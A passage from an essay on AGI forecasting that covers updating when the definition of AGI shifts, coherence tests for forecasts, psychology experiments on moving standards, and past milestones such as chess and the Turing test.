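The forecaster with two definitions at least knew about both. In 2015 many people had probably never considered whether a machine could pass university exams and still be unable to learn a job over several months, so they couldn't have put a probability on it.

Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, works out how to update in this situation. A patient might have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. His doctor then tells him that new research has split C into two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient never had a probability for C2, so under Piermont's rule he first divides his old 25% for C between the variants in any way he likes, then updates as usual. If he divides it equally, the probabilities become 57% for A, 29% for B and 14% for C1. A must stay twice as likely as B, because the news doesn't favour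 either. But the probability of C1 can be anything up to 25%, depending on how he divides C.

The forecaster's original 50% on AGI by 2025 is like disease C. They later learn to separate machines that can only pass exams and write programs from machines that can also learn a job, and find out that none of the second kind had appeared by the end of 2025. They should now be certain that AGI as they meant it in 2015 hasn't arrived if they decide that all of the 50% was about the second kind, and should stay at 50% if they decide that none of it was. This range is the same as before, but better knowledge of how people report AGI wouldn't narrow it here, because the forecaster has to decide what their own forecast meant.

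Piermont also shows that if the news is unrelated to every distinction the person had drawn before, Bayesian reasoning barely restricts the new probabilities. So a forecaster who comes to think about AGI in entirely new terms can adopt almost any probabilities without making a mistake.

### Checking a forecast against itself

Critics often look for mistakes in another way, by asking whether a forecaster's successive probabilities fit together. For a fixed event, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is:

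P(today) = expected value of P(tomorrow)

Mathematicians call this the martingale property. A forecaster who expects to be more optimistic next month should be more optimistic now. The property also means that nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update from the earlier probability alone, which is easy to check. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this condition to test the reasoning of language models.

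Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of that year and a 60% chance by the end of 2030. If 2026 ends without AGI, ruling out the dates that have passed and rescaling the rest gives a new probability for 2030 of

(0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.43

Non-arrival alone should therefore lower the forecast from 60% to 43%. The martingale property holds, because a 30% chance of moving to 100% and a 70% chance of moving to 43% average out to 60%.

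A forecaster who still says 60% at the end of 2026 may have forgotten to update, which would be incoherent. Or they may have seen enough progress during the year to offset another year without AGI. Moving from 43% back to 60% doubles the odds, so that progress would have to be twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't, which isn't much to expect from a year of AI research. The forecaster may also now mean something easier by "AGI", in which case the 60% is the probability of a different event and the calculation doesn't apply. An outsider who sees only the two forecasts can't tell which of these happened.

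### How a changed question fools the checks

A change in the definition of AGI can also look like a large update. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that by 2035 machines will pass any university exam and write working programs, and a 45% chance that they will also be able to learn most jobs unaided. If the forecaster called the first event "AGI" last year and calls the second one "AGI" now, the published forecast falls by 25 percentage points, even though the forecaster's expectations of what machines will do haven't changed.

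This forecaster is not incoherent. The usual proof of incoherence is a set of bets against the forecaster's probabilities that guarantees a profit. No such set exists here, because the two bets would pay out on different events.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test for whether people change their minds too much. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the example with 60% and 43%, both are about 0.069. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) points out that this equality holds whatever process generates the evidence. A tester therefore doesn't need to know how people decide to declare AGI, but the forecasts must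 all be about the same event.

The switch from 70% to 45% produces movement of 0.0625, while uncertainty rises from 0.21 to 0.2475. The forecaster seems to have changed their mind a good deal and ended up less sure, which looks like overreaction. If the switch is instead to an easier event with a 90% chance, movement is 0.04 and uncertainty falls by 0.12, so the forecaster seems to have become confident on very little evidence.

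Some forecasters may be inconsistent about what they mean by AGI. If a forecaster picks at random between the 70% event and the 45% event each time someone asks, each new answer adds about 0.031 of excess movement on average. This matches Augenblick and Rabin's result that random error in reported beliefs always inflates movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examined the effect on a simulated rational agent, which both this test and the martingale score would have classed as overreacting.

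Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify. They doubted that reasonable measurement error could explain an excess that large. If AGI forecasters showed the same excess, it would be much weaker evidence of faulty reasoning, because a shifting definition could produce it even if they reasoned correctly.

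Slow drift in the definition is harder to detect than a sudden switch. A forecast that falls from 60% to 40% in one step produces movement of 0.04. If it falls by two points a year for ten years, the total is only 0.004, and uncertainty is the same at the end as at the start. The direction of the change doesn't help either, because a forecaster who keeps a fixed definition and updates properly will also often lower their probability a little in each year without AGI.

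A forecaster can also pass the test while answering a different question from the reader's. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test won't detect someone whose beliefs respond rationally to evidence other than what the tester has in mind. A forecaster who has always used "AGI" to mean superintelligence would pass easily but still mislead a reader who took the forecast to be about human-level AI.

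Checks on several forecasts made at the same time have a similar weakness. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models on ten logical rules. For example, two wordings of the same question should get the same probability, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies. In more than half of the cases, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the rule about wordings by at least as much as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance would break the rule that the two must add up to 100%.

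These failures count against the model only if the questions were equivalent, so Paleka and colleagues used another language model to remove sets of questions that didn't have the intended logical relationship. Anyone doing this for "Will there be AGI by 2030?" and "Will there be human-level AI by 2030?" would probably have to define both terms first. A forecaster who gives them different probabilities may be careless, or may have thought harder than the person checking about how the terms differ.

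### Keeping the versions apart

The remedy is to treat each definition as a separate question. When the wording changes, the old question keeps its text, deadline and record of forecasts, and the new wording starts its own record. Anyone testing for coherence then compares only forecasts made under the same wording.

On the day of the change, the forecaster should answer both versions, which lets a reader separate a change of mind from a change of meaning. Suppose version A is about exams and programming, version B adds learning most jobs, and the forecaster publishes a single "AGI" figure that switches from A to B during the year:

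| | Version A | Version B | Published figure for "AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| December | 75% | 45% | 45% |

The forecaster has become more optimistic about both versions, but the published figure has fallen by 25 points. A reporter who saw only the last column would write that AGI now looks less likely.

A reader can still check that B never has a higher probability than A, since any machine that meets B also meets A. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) uses chains of such events, each implying the next, to correct the forecasts of language models. Not all definitions of AGI form a chain, though. METR's leaves out physical work and OpenAI's doesn't require expert skill, so a machine could meet either one and fail the other, and either could reasonably get the higher probability.

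Someone also has to keep judging version A until its deadline, even if everyone has lost interest in it. If people drop each version once machines meet it and report only on the rest, they are doing what the panel did when it switched to the hard definition after machines had met the easy one, and they will always report that AGI hasn't arrived.

If a forecast from 2015 didn't define "AGI", the best anyone can do is list several things the forecaster might plausibly have meant, check each against today's machines, and accept that the forecast may have been right on some readings and wrong on others. Versioning can't resolve that ambiguity after the fact.

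## Experiments on whether people change their standards when machines improve

A forecaster can learn much less from the lack of a declaration that AGI has arrived if impressive machines lead people to raise their standards. Psychologists can test whether this happens by randomly choosing which participants hear about progress in AI and then comparing their standards with those of the other participants.

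### An article about AI and an article about trees

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford became interested in the question when AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was beating the world's top players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they noticed people discussing such milestones often seemed defensive and turned to what AI couldn't yet do. Santoro and Monin then ran five studies with 5,111 participants.

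Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They thought humans share ten of them with AI, including using language, using logic, remembering things and recognising faces. They thought the other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, were distinctively human. They then asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The participants rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

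In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article titled "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read one about the remarkable features of trees. Everyone then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

This result could have other explanations. Any article that makes a non-human thing seem human might have the same effect, or participants might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. Santoro and Monin ran one study on each of these possibilities, and another in which they simply mentioned that AI was advancing. Monin told Simmons that the distinctive attributes gained importance every time.

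Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes humans share with machines, but they didn't. People who had read about AI rated logic as essential to being human as the other participants did. Santoro and Monin called their finding the "AI Effect", but it differs from the older complaint of that name, because their participants kept the attributes shared with machines on the list and gave more weight to the rest.

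A standard can still rise this way. Suppose someone scores a machine 8 out of 10 on the shared attributes and 2 out of 10 on the distinctive ones, and gives each kind a weight of 5. The machine's weighted average is 5. If the person then raises the weight of the distinctive attributes to 7, the average falls to

(5 × 8 + 7 × 2) / (5 + 7) = 4.5

The machine has become no worse, and the person values its abilities as much as before.

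But the participants rated what is essential to being human, not what counts as general intelligence. Hardly any definition of AGI requires a machine to feel love. Someone could read about AI, decide that love matters more to being human than they had thought, and still apply the definition in OpenAI's Charter exactly as before. The experiment is therefore evidence of a rising standard mainly among people who think of AGI as a machine that is like us.

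### Whether people also demote what machines can do

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, did find the drop that Santoro and Monin had expected. They ran three experiments with 920 people in China and asked about "agency", meaning the capacity to think and act, including planning and communication. In the first experiment, participants rated how essential agency was for humans on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.65 among those who had read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, 5.20 among those who had read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and 5.01 among those who had read nothing.

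The second experiment added "experience", which covers things like emotions and desires. People who had read about capable robots again rated agency lower, at 4.85 against 5.27. Experience was rated about 6.1 or 6.2 in both groups. This is nearly the reverse of what Santoro and Monin found, because the abilities shared with robots lost importance while the distinctively human ones didn't gain any.

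Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no drop because they asked about abilities, such as computation and detecting sounds, that people have long associated with machines and never rated highly. That is only a partial explanation, because Santoro and Monin's list also included language and logic. The lack of a gain in experience is easier to explain, because both groups had just read about robots, whereas Santoro and Monin compared AI with trees.

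The scale Xu and colleagues used, which ran from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans", also makes the drop hard to interpret. Someone who learns that robots can now plan might move towards the robot end because planning has become important for robots, without thinking it less important for people. So the experiments are consistent with people demoting an ability once machines have it, but don't establish that they do.

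The researchers argue that agency's importance dropped because capable robots threaten people's sense that humans are distinct. Participants who had read about such robots agreed more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring, but in the statistical analysis this feeling accounted for only about a fifth of the drop. When the third experiment manipulated the feeling directly, agency ratings differed by only 0.21 points.

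### The same picture with a different label

In experiments on art, people judge an actual piece of work, which avoids the problem of what "essential" means. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (*Defending humankind*) found that people liked the same artwork less, and considered it less creative, when it was labeled as made by AI. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

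*The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki et al., 2025) lists nine studies, including that of Millet and colleagues, in which people appreciated art less when they thought AI had made it.

Since the artwork was identical, its quality can't explain the difference. Some people probably do hold machines to a higher standard. But someone who has always thought that only a person can be creative can mark the picture down without changing their standard. The larger effect among people with this belief fits both explanations.

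The size of the penalty may matter more to a forecaster than the reason for it. Under a functional definition of AGI, someone has to decide whether a machine's work is as good as a person's, and they usually know which work is the machine's. If they mark work down because a machine did it, they could report that AGI has not arrived after it has. Judges can't make this mistake if they don't know which work is the machine's and can't tell from the work itself.

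### When people lower their view of humans

The term "human-level" compares AI with humans, so the standard also depends on what people think humans are like. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) found that machines with apparent social and emotional abilities can lead people to see other people as less human. They call this assimilation because people's view of humans moves towards their view of the machine.

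In one experiment, they gave 280 people an article about AI that ended by describing either how well or how badly it understood and responded to emotions. Participants then rated both AI and an ordinary person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mentally and emotionally mature human).

| Article's account of AI's emotional abilities | Rating of AI | Rating of a person | Gap |
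|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 27 | 83 | 57 |
| Impressive | 41 | 78 | 37 |

The gap between the ratings of people and AI was 20 points smaller among participants who had read the more impressive account. They rated AI about 14 points higher and people about 6 points lower. If a machine had to match an ordinary person on this scale, reading that account would therefore slightly lower the standard as well as raise the machine's rating.

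The effect also appeared in a choice with something at stake. After reading about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses, participants could enter a draw for a gift card from either Amazon or Costco. Of those who had read about emotionally capable AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others.

Machines can also make people see humans as less human. In another experiment, Kim and McGill showed 451 people a video of the same humanoid robot either dancing, which made it seem to have more of a mind, or doing parkour. When the robot's described abilities were comparable to a person's, those who saw it dance dehumanised people in general more than those who saw the parkour did, scoring 3.32 out of 7 against 2.99. But some participants also read that the robot could see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray, and among them the order reversed, with 2.83 for the dance and 3.16 for the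 parkour. Kim and McGill propose that such plainly non-human abilities remind people that the robot belongs in a different category.

Today's AI systems might do either, since they chat in a friendly way and also prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Kim and McGill's third study gives some reason to doubt that thinking ability alone would lower people's view of humans. They described an AI therapist to one group, an AI that made medical diagnoses to another, and a simple survey program to a third. Only the therapist led people to see others as less human. Most definitions of AGI are about cognitive tasks, so the AI they describe is closer to the diagnostic program.

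The direction of the effect can depend on whose mind people are asked about. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) found that thinking of language models as humanlike enhanced people's perception of their own minds but made other people's minds seem less unique.

### Counting milder failures

People's standards can also move without any threat to their sense of being special. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours between purple and blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom blue dots stayed common kept judging each colour the same way.

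The change happened even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they told students to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue. Levari and colleagues also found that people saw neutral faces as threatening once threatening ones became rare. In their last study, participants played members of an ethics board and rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals once clearly unethical ones became rare.

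As serious AI failures become rarer, people may likewise start to count milder lapses as failures. This is an inference, since Levari and colleagues' participants weren't judging AI, but such a shift would distort the record. Suppose a reviewer grades 1,000 answers from an AI system, of which 300 are badly wrong and 200 have a minor flaw. The reviewer counts all of the badly wrong answers and a quarter of the slightly flawed ones as failures, for a total of 350. The next system gives only 60 badly wrong answers and again 200 with a minor flaw, but the reviewer now counts three quarters of the slightly flawed ones, for a total of 210. Recorded failures have fallen by only 40%, even though serious errors have fallen by 80%.

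The inference has a substantial limit, because radiologists and airport screeners tend to make the opposite mistake and overlook tumours or weapons when these are rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the difference to whether people find out if they were right. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue as blue became rare, just as in the original study, but when they were told after every dot whether they were correct, they called fewer of them blue.

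Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they say "blue" and compensate by saying it more, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious about saying it. If this carries over to AI, standards should rise most for work such as essays or advice, where nobody tells the reader whether a complaint was justified. For computer code that plainly runs or fails, people might instead start letting rare mistakes through.

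Researchers also disagree about how general the original effect is. Albrecht and Spektor note in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that it seems to occur when people judge women's body size but not men's. They also describe a later experiment by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category came to include more extreme examples. AI's failures may well change in the same way. If an AI agent seldom made mistakes but occasionally deleted a company's database, people might go on forgiving its minor lapses because they would seem small by comparison.

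### From a questionnaire to a verdict on AGI

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public or students, and they answered soon after reading a short text or within a single session. A forecaster needs to know how researchers, journalists and expert panels will judge AI over ten years or more, during which people may get used to capable machines. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin pointed out that their participants had read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and asked whether regular users still feel threatened. Xu and colleagues' participants did react to a text that mentioned ChatGPT, but they were answering a different question.

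A forecaster also cannot use the results to estimate the miss rate for AGI. A shift of a third of a point on a seven-point scale might change no one's verdict, or it might change the verdicts of many people who were nearly undecided. But the experiments make it harder to assume that the miss rate is the same however fast machines improve, because just hearing about progress changed what people considered important.

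A written criterion should prevent most of this. Levari and colleagues' students relied on their own sense of "blue", and neither instructions nor money stopped it from shifting, whereas a colour meter would have given the same reading for the same colour throughout. But few criteria for AGI are that exact. If a definition requires a system to complete complicated projects, someone has to decide whether a project with one small error is complete, and may decide differently once large errors have become rare.

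A forecaster can check for this by copying the design of the dot experiment, which compared early and late judgements of the same colours. They would keep a sample of AI work and its grades from the year of the forecast, and later mix that work, unlabelled, with new work for the graders to mark. If the graders fail work that passed the first time, the standard has risen, and the share of changed grades indicates by how much.

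## Past milestones: were the goalposts moved or corrected?

Nobody in 1950 or 1980 kept a graded sample of what they would accept as machine intelligence. But before machines could do arithmetic, chess or conversation, some people wrote down what they thought each required, so we can compare their views with what they and others said afterwards. Each time, people thought less of the task once a machine had done it. They may have been protecting a belief about human uniqueness, or they may have learned something about the task.

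### Arithmetic

For most of history, schools taught calculation alongside reading and writing as a basic skill of an educated mind. It has since "almost ceased to count as an intellectual activity", as Daston writes in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had noticed the change by 1943. In a passage that appears in Today in Science History's *Calculator Quotes*, he wrote that machines did sums better than the cleverest people and that arithmetic had "come to be less respected" as it grew easier. Intelligence testers went the same way. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, cites the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who in 1984 drew on earlier work by John Horn to describe how calculation was losing weight in intelligence tests. (It never disappeared from them. The Wechsler scales, which psychologists use widely, still include arithmetic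 problems.)

In Daston's history, arithmetic began to lose its standing before calculating machines arrived, which complicates what looks like a clear case of the AI effect. In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to compute some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight others broke them down into simple steps. Seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic then did millions of additions and subtractions. Prony described their methods as "purely mechanical". Charles Babbage, who designed an early calculating engine, said much the same of their work in 1832, about forty years before reliable calculating machines were widely on sale. Both men had lowered their opinion of arithmetic after seeing how little training people needed to do it.

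Testers may also have had a practical reason to care less about calculation. Once every schoolchild can own a calculator, employers and teachers learn less about how someone will cope in life from their skill at long division. A tester who drops long division for that reason isn't defending human uniqueness or correcting a theory of intelligence.

Hardly anyone would now want to restore skill at arithmetic as the standard for machine intelligence. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but can do nothing else, so anyone using that standard would have had to declare far too early that machine intelligence had arrived.

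### Chess

Alan Turing was at first happy to use chess as a test bed for machine intelligence. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) reports that Turing's critics Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi dismissed chess in 1949 because it follows fixed rules. They wanted a machine to master human language instead, and Gonçalves traces Turing's choice of conversation in 1950 to their demand.

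In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a chess program could beat everyone only if it had general intelligence, and that such a program might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a single game in 1996 and in a match in 1997. After the 1996 game, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a program could get the same result without deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

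Hofstadter lowered his opinion of chess only after a machine had succeeded, which is what people who complain about moving goalposts object to. But he had also predicted what else the winning program would be able to do, and that prediction was wrong. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Write G for "the machine is generally intelligent" and W for "the machine can beat anyone at chess". Then

P(G | W) = P(W | G) × P(G) / [P(W | G) × P(G) + P(W | not G) × P(not G)]

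Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the best machine of some future year will be generally intelligent, and a 90% chance that a generally intelligent machine could beat anyone at chess. If a machine without general intelligence has only a 1% chance of doing so, a win raises the probability of general intelligence from 10% to 91%. If that chance is 50%, the same win raises it only to 17%. Hofstadter's view in 1979 implied a figure of around 1%, and Deep Blue's victory showed him that this was far too low.

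He therefore had good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, but a forecaster would not have been justified in rewriting an old forecast to match. Someone who predicted in 1979 that AGI would arrive by 2000, with victory at chess as the criterion, was right that machines would win at chess by then but had chosen a bad criterion for AGI.

### The Turing test

Machines took much longer to master the conversation that Turing's critics had asked for. The first results from a properly controlled test came out in March 2025. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then had to say which was the person. The participants, 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158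 online workers, played 1,023 games.

Some of the AI systems received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others were also told to play a particular persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, to check that interrogators were paying attention. They later ran a version that lasted fifteen minutes, with 205 new participants and OpenAI's newer GPT-5. These are the shares of games in which the interrogator mistook the machine for the person:

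| System | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

A rate of 50% would mean interrogators did no better than chance. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored above that, so interrogators judged it to be the human more often than they chose the real person. They usually recognized ELIZA as a machine, which makes it hard to argue that they were all guessing.

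Turing expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. People didn't react that way in 2025. The result barely made the news, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Benjamin Bergen himself said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that seeing machines pass the test "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

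Jones and Bergen have good evidence for that view. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and made small talk in 61%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a witness didn't know something an AI would have known. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its success rate without changing its knowledge. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it could write programs and ELIZA could only rearrange what people typed. So a capable machine can fail the test, and it has to hide some of its abilities in order to pass.

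Kabbach would not count GPT-4.5's 73% as a pass. The machine is supposed to be indistinguishable from an ordinary person, and one that interrogators choose as the human far more than half of the time is distinguishable. This objection doesn't apply to LLaMa, whose 56% was statistically no different from chance. Jones and Bergen add that people also differ in how human they seem, so interrogators could choose one real person over another most of the time.

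The persona is a more serious problem. Gonçalves points out that Turing excluded machines engineered specifically to pass, and that he said in 1951 that arranging a machine's education to produce a planned result was like hiding a man inside it. A page of instructions on how to sound like a shy teenager comes fairly close to that. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a language model without any would fail trivially by identifying itself as an AI. Gonçalves accepts that language models can now pass.

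### Two explanations for the same record

The case for moved goalposts is strongest for the Turing test, because Turing's own critics told him that chess was too easy and that a machine would have to master conversation. Machines now have, and many people say that conversation was not a good test either. Gonçalves asks who, before this happened, would have claimed that learning and using language takes no intelligence. In Scientific American, Deni Ellis Béchard quotes a friend who thinks that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman. Anyone who would have said so then but denies it now has changed their standard.

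People also have a plausible motive for moving the goalposts. Hofstadter has argued that, to preserve humanity's distinction, they downgrade a task to a mere mechanical ability. Turing expected experts to be especially prone to something like this. In 1948 he wrote that people have little temptation to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour they can explain and predict. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people as interrogators. The experiments on people's reactions to news about AI give Hofstadter's explanation some support, though their results differ on which abilities people downgrade.

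The other explanation is that people used each task as a proxy for an ability they couldn't measure directly, and machines then did the task without the ability. François Chollet argued this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays it brilliantly must be good at learning, and will probably be good at learning other things. A machine can get the same skill from rules written by its programmers, or from far more practice than a person could get in a lifetime, so its skill is weak evidence of how well it would handle something new. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice.

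People sometimes discount a machine's failures as well as its successes, so keeping machines out can't be their only aim. Interrogators recognised GPT-4o as a machine about as easily as ELIZA, but I know of nobody who concluded that the two are equally intelligent. People could see that the test had missed what GPT-4o can do. They discounted Deep Blue's success for the same reason, saying that the test was a poor measure of intelligence.

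But calling a task a proxy can also be an excuse. No task measures general ability perfectly, so a critic can always say that the latest one was only a proxy. The explanation must therefore be one that evidence could disprove.

### How to tell a correction from an excuse

To tell whether a critic moved the goalposts, we can check whether they made the objection before the machine succeeded. Jefferson and Polanyi dismissed chess almost fifty years before Deep Blue won, so they can't have been reacting to its victory. Likewise, the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave a talk called "The Turing Test Considered Harmful" in 1995, when no program could come close to passing. This check only works for one person at a time, so Polanyi's objection in 1949 doesn't count in Hofstadter's favor. In a large enough field, somebody will have objected to any test in advance, and everyone else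 can quote them later.

One can also ask whether a machine's success came with the wider abilities people expected. For calculators and Deep Blue, it plainly didn't. The models that pass the Turing test can also write programs, pass professional exams and solve difficult mathematical problems. They still lack some abilities people would expect of a good conversationalist, such as reliably remembering next month what they learned today. But dismissing the Turing test in exactly the same way as chess ignores how many more abilities came with passing it.

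The critic should also name a replacement and stick to it. *Summits and Goalposts* takes a version of this rule from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers who believed in Newton's theory defended it by proposing an unseen planet and calculating where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe also changed their model to save it, but they kept adding circles to fit what they had already seen, without predicting anything new.

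*Summits and Goalposts* counts Chollet among the Newtonians. His 2019 paper came with a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI, on which the best systems of the time scored around 5%. When OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024, he and his colleagues issued a harder version, and in March 2026 a third one that also tests exploration and planning. *Summits and Goalposts* treats these changes as legitimate because each version specifies in advance what counts as success.

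That seems right about each version alone, but it doesn't quite settle the matter for the series. If a harder set of puzzles always follows a success, "AI has not passed ARC-AGI" can stay true as long as Chollet and his colleagues keep writing puzzles. To prevent this, they would have to say in advance which version a machine would have to pass to change their minds about general intelligence. A forecaster can still use the scores by keeping a separate record for each version.

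| | Objection came first? | Wider abilities followed? | Replacement named in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Yes, from Prony and Babbage | No | No |
| Chess | Yes from Turing's critics, no from Hofstadter | No | Yes, mastery of language |
| Turing test | Yes, from Hayes and Ford among others | Many did | By a few critics, such as Chollet |

I think people corrected a mistake when they stopped treating arithmetic and chess as signs of intelligence. The Turing test is a mixed case. Jones and Bergen found good reasons to doubt that it measures intelligence, but people who had always treated conversation as the real test and offered no other until machines passed it have moved the goalposts.

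### Predictions that were simply wrong

Shifting definitions don't excuse the most famous early forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do". This is a demanding functional definition, and the forecast was wrong under any meaning of "capable". In 1985 no machine could clean a house, teach a class or run a shop. The best-known systems encoded the knowledge of human experts and worked only in very narrow fields.

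Simon's prediction failed by its original standard, so there was no chance that an arrival had gone unnoticed. A forecaster in 1985 should have cut their confidence in Simon's view of the problem by the full amount that Bayes' rule requires. The same goes for an earlier prediction by Simon and his colleague Allen Newell, who said in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty years under the same rules of chess.

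The predictions of Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, are harder to grade. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially" solved within a generation, but he gave no way to tell whether it had been. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting, in three to eight years, a machine with the general intelligence of an average human that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Whether or not he said it, the list is a better criterion than the 1967 sentence, because anyone could see in 1978 that no machine met it. Today's language models could read Shakespeare and tell a joke.

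I suspect that these forecasts came partly from the mistake Hofstadter made about chess. Simon and Newell had built a program that proved theorems in logic, which was hard for people and looked like a large part of general intelligence. When a proxy is much easier than the ability it stands for, early success makes the rest seem close, so forecasters who trust the proxy expect AGI too early. When they later discard it, they have a good reason to push their dates later, though an outsider may accuse them of moving the goalposts.

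### Is AGI already here?

The psychologist Gary Marcus denies that the definition was ever very unclear. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he repeats the one he wrote in May 2023, which requires a flexible, general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who had helped popularise the term, approved it at the time. Marcus says that other people have moved their goalposts but he has not. He objects to definitions based on economic value because separate narrow systems could in principle do every job. He objects even more to definitions based on profit because the iPhone would have met them long ago.

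Marcus deserves credit for writing his standard down and sticking to it. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also proposed concrete tests. A machine would have to follow the plot and characters' motives in a film or novel, cook competently in any kitchen, and turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check. These are much easier to judge than "resourcefulness". They also show how much a single definition leaves open, because cooking needs a robot and many definitions of AGI ignore physical work.

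Marcus's history is less convincing. He presents the definition in OpenAI's Charter as a departure from what people in the field had meant, but OpenAI published it in 2018, five years before he wrote his own. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition was already partly about replacing people in industrial and military work. Marcus can show that one definition has been stable since 2023, but not that everyone who made a forecast was using it.

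In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues take the opposite view and answer yes. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. As Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they then drop requirements that no individual person meets. Since nobody is perfect or has mastered every field, they don't require a machine to be perfect or master every field. They also don't require it to think the way humans do or surpass them.

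They divide the evidence into levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, the next includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say that language models have reached the first two, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They still reject earlier proxies. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite its superhuman arithmetic.

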